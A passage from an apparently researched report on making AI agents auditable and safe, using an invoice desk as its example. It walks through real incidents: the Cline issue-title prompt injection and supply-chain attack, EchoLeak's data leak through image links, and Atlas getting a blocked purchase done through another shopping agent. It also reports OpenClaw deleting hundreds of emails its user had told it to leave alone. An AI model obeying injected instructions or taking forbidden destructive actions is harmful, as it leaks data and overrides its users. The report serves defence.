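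Shanghooshabad, who works at JPMorgan Chase, says that developing a new agent now takes hours instead of weeks, but calls this an anecdotal observation and leaves an empirical study for later.

### What an auditable run records

To explain a payment months later, a company needs to know which procedure ran, what information it had and who approved the result. A record for one invoice could look like this:

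| Record | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Workflow version | Version 14, with its cryptographic fingerprint |
| Inputs | The original email, plus the supplier record and purchase order as they were at the time |
| Each bounded model call | The model and prompt versions, and the output: supplier, order number, $1,840 |
| Checks | Account on file, amount within 5%, total below $10,000: all passed |
| Approvals | None required, or who approved, when, and what they saw |
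| Action | Payment reference and time |

The sample drug-coverage program logs much less, only the decision and the label "v1.0". An auditor could use that entry to find the rule that led to a refusal, but not what the model had read in the patient's chart. If the model had missed a diagnosis, the resulting refusal would look the same in the log as a correct one.

#### What replay can establish

With a full record, an auditor can replay the run by giving the same version of the code the same inputs and the stored model outputs, with payments switched off. If the replay reaches a different decision, someone has altered the record or it lacks something the code depends on, such as the date. If it reaches the same decision, the auditor knows that this code would approve this payment given those values. Replay can also show which past payments a newly discovered bug affected.

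The model outputs have to come from the record because a model may not give the same answer twice. On the function-calling tasks, direct model calls gave reproducible results only 95% of the time, even at the setting meant to minimise randomness. If an invoice model varied as much, calling it again on a year's 50,000 invoices could change about 2,500 of the results.

Trooskens and colleagues measure consistency as entropy:

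H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of runs on the same input that give output i. If every run gives the same output, H is 0, the reported value for the compiled function-calling programs. H is also 0 for a program that always returns the same wrong amount.

Replay therefore can't show that the decision was correct. It can't show whether the goods arrived, whether the supplier record was already false, or whether the manager who clicked "approve" had read the invoice. To check whether the model read the invoice correctly, somebody has to compare its output with the original document.

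### Keeping a workflow up to date

A workflow that worked last month can fail when something it depends on changes. A renamed field in the purchase-order database is easy to notice because the lookup fails or a type check rejects the result. A missing result is more dangerous if the next step is a model call, because the model may make one up. When Qiu and colleagues removed a check from their memory-failure workflow and the analysis step returned nothing, the workflow reported a made-up memory leak. With the check in place, it stops and reports which step failed.

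A new invoice layout can cause errors that nobody notices. Text-matching code may fail outright on the new layout, while a model will probably still return something in the right format. If a supplier starts listing the total both before and after tax, the model could extract the wrong one. Trooskens and colleagues didn't study such drift over long periods, but they say companies need to monitor for it. The desk could have staff check a sample of invoices each week and look for suppliers whose mismatch rate suddenly rises.

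Changing the model inside a bounded call can have the same effect, even though the workflow's code doesn't change. The company should treat a new model or prompt as a new version of the workflow and compare its results with known answers again.

Software can't detect a change in the company's own rules. If the finance department lowers the threshold for a second approval from $10,000 to $5,000, every field keeps its name and type, and the old workflow keeps running without errors. Someone in finance has to know that the rule is in the code and ask for an update.

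Updates also add review time. If the workflow changes 12 times a year and each change takes 10 hours to test and review, that adds 120 hours, or about nine seconds per invoice. This is more than the seven seconds per invoice for the original 100 hours of work, but still small compared with the time spent handling exceptions.

#### Who approves a new version

In Trooskens and colleagues' process, passing the automated checks is enough for release. Qi and colleagues go further by letting a model rewrite a function when its tests fail. The program uses the new version as soon as it passes every test, and they describe no human approval step.

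This would be risky at an invoice desk. If the tests were last year's honest invoices, nearly all of which match their purchase orders, a new version that left out the purchase-order check would pay them correctly and pass. The tests also need invoices that the workflow must refuse, such as ones with a false account number, a duplicate order or an inflated amount. People should write these cases independently of the model that writes the code, since a model that omits a rule may also omit the test for it.

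Shanghooshabad adds another review when someone changes a step that several workflows share. A registry finds every workflow that depends on the step and notifies the owners, and each workflow must go through review again before it adopts the change. For example, if the invoice desk and the expenses department both use a "find supplier" step, a change made for expenses can't reach the invoice desk without a review there. However, the paper allows the reviewer to be an AI agent.

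Clark and Wilson's principle of dividing a transaction among several people also applies to changing the workflow. An engineer could write the new version, a finance manager could approve any change to the payment rules, and a security reviewer could approve any new tool. To let the finance manager judge a change without reading the code, the company can run the old and new versions on last year's invoices with payments switched off, and show the manager every invoice the two versions handle differently. For example, if raising the tolerance from 5% to 6% would have led to another 300 invoices being paid, the manager can review those invoices.

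Some changes can't wait for a full review. If the company discovers a fraud in progress, an engineer should be able to block a supplier immediately, since the worst result is a delayed payment and a few more exceptions. A change that allows payments the old version would have refused should always go through full review.

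## Incidents, field reports and surveys from deployed systems

In December 2025, the makers of Cline, an open-source AI coding assistant, set up an agent to read each new issue (a problem report) on the project's GitHub page and write a first response. Anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue, and its title went straight into the agent's prompt.

The agent's job was to read and reply, but it could also edit files, search the web and run shell commands. *Post-mortem*, Cline's own account of what followed (Rizwan, 2026), compares this to giving every GitHub user shell access.

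### From an issue title to a software release

The security researcher Adnan Khan (adnanthekhan) found the flaw and described it in *Clinejection*. He tested it on a copy of the project, using an issue title that contained a fake tool error and an instruction to install a helper package before continuing. The agent, running on Claude Opus 4.5, installed the package in every test, though Khan doesn't say how many tests he ran. In the Gray Swan tests described earlier, only 4.7% of single attempts succeeded against the same model. The rate may have been higher in Khan's tests because the fake error looked like part of the job. Gong and colleagues found that models follow such injections more often.

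The full attack has four steps:

1. The agent installs the package, which runs the attacker's code.
2. That code floods a cache that all the project's automated jobs share, so that GitHub deletes the genuine files in it.
3. The code puts altered files in their place.
4. The nightly release job loads the altered files, which send the attacker the credentials for publishing Cline.

The release job was itself a fixed workflow that ran the same coded steps every night. It exposed the credentials because it relied on a cache that a less secure job could write to.

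Khan reported the flaw on January 1, 2026, but Cline acted only after he made it public on February 9. It removed the agent within 30 minutes, then deleted the wrong credential while trying to revoke the exposed one. On February 17, someone used the exposed credential to publish a version of Cline's command-line tool that also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source agent. Cline released a corrected version about eight hours later.

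The security company StepSecurity counted roughly 4,000 downloads in that time, according to *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*. The number of affected developers may be lower, since automated systems also download packages. An Endor Labs researcher quoted by The Hacker News (2026) rated the impact as low, partly because the installation didn't start OpenClaw's background service.

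The attacker probably got in through an issue title, but this is not certain. Khan found signs of tampering in the nightly jobs from January 31 to February 3 and calls the triage agent the most obvious route, but says the starting point is unclear. Rizwan explains how an attacker could have used that route but does not say that this one did. A separate investigation, *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, concludes that the attacker found Khan's test material before he published it and did exploit the triage agent.

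A fixed workflow would have blocked this route. A bounded model call could have chosen a label for each issue and code could have posted a standard reply, leaving the model no way to run a command. Cline could also have blocked the route by removing the shell. Khan recommended removing the tools for running general commands and changing files, and Rizwan says any future automation will be read-only, with no shell. Neither asks for fixed steps. Cline could also have stopped the attack at a later stage by keeping the release job away from the shared cache or by revoking the right credential.

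The agent's GitHub permissions allowed it to read the project's code and write on issues, but not to change the code. Someone reviewing these permissions would have underestimated what the agent could do, as with the Anthropic agent that got a fix made by messaging another agent.

### An inbox deleted without an attacker

Another OpenClaw failure that month involved no attacker. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked it to check her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she told it to. It deleted hundreds of emails. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was on, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, which quotes her posts.

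Yue had used the same setup on a small test inbox for weeks. Her real inbox was so large that OpenClaw had to condense its context, and she says her instruction to wait was lost in the process. Her explanation may be incomplete, because she had also been deleting instructions that told the agent to be proactive and thinks she may have missed some. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) describes the agent as ignoring her commands, but if Yue is right, her instruction to wait was no longer in its context.

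OpenClaw was able to delete emails, and the only safeguard was an instruction in the prompt not to. Yue wanted only suggestions, so the agent didn't need to be able to delete anything. A per-run plan for making suggestions would also have had no deletion step.

If she also wanted help with the deleting, a fixed workflow could make one model call per email, with "keep", "archive" or "delete" as the only answers allowed. Code could then list the results and delete only the emails she ticked. Each call would read a single email, so a large inbox wouldn't fill the context. Software that asked her to approve each deletion would also have enforced her rule, but with hundreds of requests she might have started approving them without looking.

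Afterwards, the agent told her it had saved her rule to its memory. That may make the rule harder to lose, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it.

The weeks of successful tests were weaker evidence than they seemed because the test inbox was too small to cause the problem. A company testing an invoice agent should therefore include its largest batches and longest email threads.

### A leak from a model that couldn't send email

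Microsoft 365 Copilot had much less power to act than either of these agents, but researchers at the security company Aim Security still got it to leak data. Copilot answers employees' questions using their emails and files. According to Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, a case study that draws heavily on Aim's own report, Copilot couldn't send email on its own. The attack used the way its answers appeared on the screen:

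1. The attacker emails an employee. The message contains instructions for Copilot, worded like a normal request to the recipient so that Microsoft's injection filter misses them.
2. The employee later asks Copilot a question, and Copilot retrieves the email along with confidential material.
3. Copilot writes an answer containing an image link, with the confidential data in the link's address.
4. The employee's software automatically tries to load the image, which sends the address, and the data in it, to the attacker.

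Microsoft had blocked images from unknown websites, so the researchers routed the request through a Microsoft Teams service on the approved list. The employee didn't have to click anything.

This was a demonstration on a real product, although the paper's title describes it as a real-world exploit. Aim reported it privately, Microsoft fixed it in May 2025, and there was no evidence that anyone had used it against customers.

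EchoLeak shows that a model can leak data even if it has no tool for sending it. A fixed workflow that always retrieved documents, asked the model for an answer and displayed it would have leaked the data in the same way, because the attack needed no extra step from the model.

Showing Copilot's answers as plain text, with no links or images, would have stopped this attack, because the data would have stayed on the employee's screen. A policy like the one in FIDES, which allows data to go only to people permitted to read it, would have worked only if its designers had realised that loading an image sends data.

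Reddy and Gujral recommend separating external content from internal documents, for example by tagging the external content and telling the model never to follow commands inside the tags. Ye and colleagues found that labels affect a model only weakly, so tags alone seem unreliable. The invoice workflow has stronger protection because each extraction call reads one supplier's email and nothing confidential. Even if a clerk's screen loaded an image from the model's notes, there would be little to leak.

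TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* describes a September 2026 demonstration in which Check Point Research extracted a victim's Gmail data through ChatGPT. ChatGPT runs code in isolated containers with no direct internet access, but different users' containers all got their software from one internal service, where they could also attach notes that the others could read. Check Point used these notes to send instructions to the victim's agent and to get the data out. OpenAI has since closed this route. As in the Cline attack, the weak point was shared storage that wouldn't appear on a list of the agent's tools.

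### Customer service, banking and shopping

Customer service chatbots often have only a few permitted actions, such as looking up an order or emailing the customer a transcript of the chat. Heaton (2026), in *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?*, describes how the researcher Inti De Ceukelaire exploited the transcript feature. He forged a sender's address to make some chatbots treat him as a genuine customer. He then typed an instruction that got the chatbot to write what was in effect a phishing email and send it to someone else from the company's address. These were tests, and De Ceukelaire earned more than $50,000 in rewards from his work on such chatbots.

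The action was narrow, but the attacker could influence both the recipient and the message. Code that sent transcripts only to the address already on a customer's account would have stopped him from choosing the recipient. Making the model send an exact transcript would have helped less, because the transcript includes whatever the attacker typed.

Banks face a different problem because other companies' agents log in to their customers' accounts. *Banks are struggling to protect customers from their own AI agents* (Mother Jones, October 2026) relayed reports that leading US banks had found unapproved agents in customers' accounts, sometimes acting outside their users' instructions. JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup and Bank of America were restricting automated agents, and many banks gave certain AI tools read-only access.

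A bank can't review the steps of a customer's third-party agent, so it has to rely on limiting what the agent can do in the account. Read-only access prevents transfers, but the agent can still pass on what it reads. Mother Jones doesn't report how many accounts were affected or whether customers lost money.

Blocking an action for one agent can also fail if another agent will do it. Gulf News' *WhatsApp warning* describes tests of the agent in OpenAI's Atlas browser, which the security company Zenity presented in August 2026. In one test, the researchers asked the agent to sign up for a newsletter, and hidden text on the page got it to message every contact in the user's WhatsApp account. In another, OpenAI's safety measures stopped Atlas from completing an Amazon purchase, so the researchers had it ask Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, which completed the purchase without any manipulation.

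Taking the payment tool away from a company's invoice agent would not solve the problem if the agent could ask a purchasing agent to pay. The code that makes the payment has to check the purchase order, so that the check applies whichever agent asks.

### The missing count of safe runs

These cases show how deployed systems can fail, but not how often. Cline's triage agent was available for 50 days, and neither Rizwan nor Khan says how many issues it handled without trouble. The reports on Copilot, ChatGPT, Atlas and the customer service chatbots describe researchers looking for weaknesses, so they are even weaker evidence of how often ordinary use goes wrong.

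The design with more reported incidents can still be the safer one if it is used more often. Suppose reporters found ten thefts from open-ended invoice agents and two from fixed workflows. If the agents had paid ten million invoices and the workflows one million, the workflows would have had twice as many thefts per invoice. Reporters may also be more likely to cover an AI agent that deletes a researcher's inbox than an accounting program that pays the wrong supplier, which would skew the counts.

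A clean record doesn't prove that the true failure rate is zero, as with the invented test of 50 attacks in the first section. After 50,000 invoices without a theft, the theft rate could still be about 6 in 100,000. And if no thief had tried, the record would be no evidence of how well the system resists attack.

### Larson's critical alerts

Repeated ordinary use can reveal failures too small to make the news. In *Agents as scaffolding for recurring tasks*, Will Larson describes an agent that handled security alerts about the code his company uses. GitHub labels each alert by severity. The agent was supposed to pick out the critical ones, work out who was responsible for the code and notify them in Slack.

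After the agent moved from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.4, it became quite good at finding the right people, using clues such as recent code changes. But it couldn't reliably limit its notices to critical alerts. Larson repeatedly revised the prompt, with many capitalised warnings, but the agent still sent notices about high-severity alerts and occasionally medium-severity ones. He didn't use it more widely because he didn't want to interrupt colleagues needlessly.

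He then had Claude rewrite the process so that code controlled the order of the steps:

1. Code reads the severity of each alert and drops the ones that aren't important or need no action.
2. Code groups the rest by project.
3. An agent works out whom to notify.
4. A second agent writes the Slack message.

Larson reports that this works 100% of the time, though he doesn't say how many runs that covers or claim that the agent always picks the right person. The improvement makes sense because severity is a labelled field, so code can check exactly whether it is "critical" without needing a model to decide.

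Larson notes that instead of building a new workflow, he could have kept the original agent and checked each message for lower-severity alerts before it went out. He knew this would work but found it unsatisfying. In the third step of the new workflow, an agent still decides how to search for the responsible person. That seems reasonable when a mistake only briefly distracts someone, but it would be less so if the agent were choosing whom to pay.

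Larson now recommends starting with an agent that controls the whole task, to learn where the difficulties are, and then moving control into code until the model does only what it is good at. He says he gives a coding agent the logs, the old prompt and brief instructions, and the conversion usually takes a few minutes. A payment workflow would need far more testing and review than that.

His method does help with one of the main difficulties of fixed workflows, that nobody knows all the cases in advance. An invoice desk could let an open-ended agent propose actions for a month without letting it carry them out. The logs would show which cases come up often enough to justify adding a branch to the workflow.

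### How other companies limit their agents

Larson's approach appears to be common. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, studied how organisations build the agents they actually use. They interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners between April and November 2025. They based their main results on the 86 survey responses about systems in production or pilot use, and because every question was optional, the number of answers varies:

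| Question | Source | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How many steps does the agent take before a person intervenes? | 60 survey responses | 68% take ten or fewer, 47% fewer than five |
| Who mainly uses it? | 67 survey responses | 52% serve the organisation's own employees |
| How do you evaluate it? | 31 survey responses | 74% have people check its outputs |
| What is the biggest challenge? | 29 survey responses | 38% say core technical performance |
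| Does it follow a structured workflow? | 20 interviews | 16 do |

The 68% therefore describes about 41 of the 60 systems, not two-thirds of the 306 practitioners. Even if the 60 systems were a random sample, the true share could be from about 56% to 79%. The sample wasn't random, because the researchers recruited people through Berkeley events, an online course, social media and their professional networks. The paper's text also sometimes says "fewer than 10" steps instead of "at most 10".

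A structured workflow in this study can also be looser than a fixed workflow. For example, one team's agent helps clinicians get insurance approval. It always looks up the patient's coverage, reviews medical necessity and identifies risks, in that order, but decides how to complete each step. Only one of the 20 teams let an agent explore without such constraints, and that team ran it in an isolated environment with automated checks on the results.

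#### Reliability or security

Reliability seems to have been the main reason for limiting the number of steps. The interviewed teams said they set limits because problems were complex, models' plans were unpredictable and long runs were too slow. They put quality and correctness ahead of security.

The survey's ranking of challenges is weaker evidence on this point. "Core technical performance" covers reliability, but also speed and the ability to serve more users. Security was grouped with testing and connecting to older software under "system integration and validation". So the 38% doesn't show how many practitioners would have ranked reliability above security.

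Security influenced limits on access more. Six of the 20 teams kept their agents read-only, and three ran theirs in isolated or simulated environments. One team gave its agent the same permissions as the person using it, but reported that agents could still get around these controls when tools and documents had conflicting permissions.

A limit of ten steps would give little protection against an attacker. The attack on Cline's agent began with a single installation command, and the attack in Rashidi's experiment took two turns.

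The teams whose agents served people outside the organisation used tighter restrictions, including fixed sequences of actions and required human approval at critical points. The invoice desk is more like these agents than the many that serve only employees, because it reads strangers' email all day.

Restricting agents is common, but the study doesn't show that it makes them safer. It focused on systems that had reached production or pilot use and didn't compare their failure rates with those of less restricted agents. Companies might restrict agents because it works, because they are cautious, or because the models of 2025 couldn't manage longer tasks. Pan and colleagues present their findings as qualitative evidence of how practitioners work rather than fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

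### Advice from SANS, AWS and government

Security guidance puts more weight on permissions than on procedures. In September 2026, specialists from the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, and AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, published advice for companies whose agents are in use or under development. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* quotes their central rule, "The model is never the control". Their main recommendations would apply to an invoice desk as follows:

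| Recommendation | On the invoice desk |
| --- | --- |
| Refuse every tool call that a policy doesn't explicitly allow | The agent can't change bank details unless someone has written a rule permitting it |
| Don't give one agent sensitive data, untrusted content and a way to communicate externally | The model that reads suppliers' emails can't also see other suppliers' prices and send mail |
| Send high-impact actions to a person, however confident the model is | A clerk approves large payments |
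| Keep backups where the agent's credentials can't reach them | Staff can restore altered supplier records |
| Suspend the agent automatically when it crosses a set threshold | Payments stop if the day's total is unusually high |

These measures would have helped in several of the incidents. A policy that allowed only the tools needed for triage would have kept Cline's agent from using a shell, and requiring approval would have stopped OpenClaw's deletions. Designers following the second recommendation might still have missed the danger in EchoLeak, because Copilot had no tool for sending email and they would have had to count loading an image as external communication.

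None of these measures sets the order of an agent's steps, and neither does the UK National Cyber Security Centre's advice, discussed in the first section, to plan for a confused model. Reddy and Gujral match each stage of EchoLeak to controls in a US government security catalogue from NIST, including least privilege, limits on where information can flow, and audit records. None of the controls they list requires a set procedure.

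Anthropic's four review questions also do not require a fixed order of steps, although its developer guide favours workflows for well-defined tasks. A company can follow both kinds of advice by fixing the order of the steps and restricting each tool.

The order of tool calls can still matter when every tool has a sensible policy. SANS and AWS recommend software that evaluates each tool call individually, based on what it touches and what would happen if it went wrong. For the invoice desk, such a policy might allow any payment under $10,000 to an account on file, including a $6,000 payment for which the agent had never looked up the purchase order. The restricted payment tool described earlier would prevent this because it does the lookup itself.
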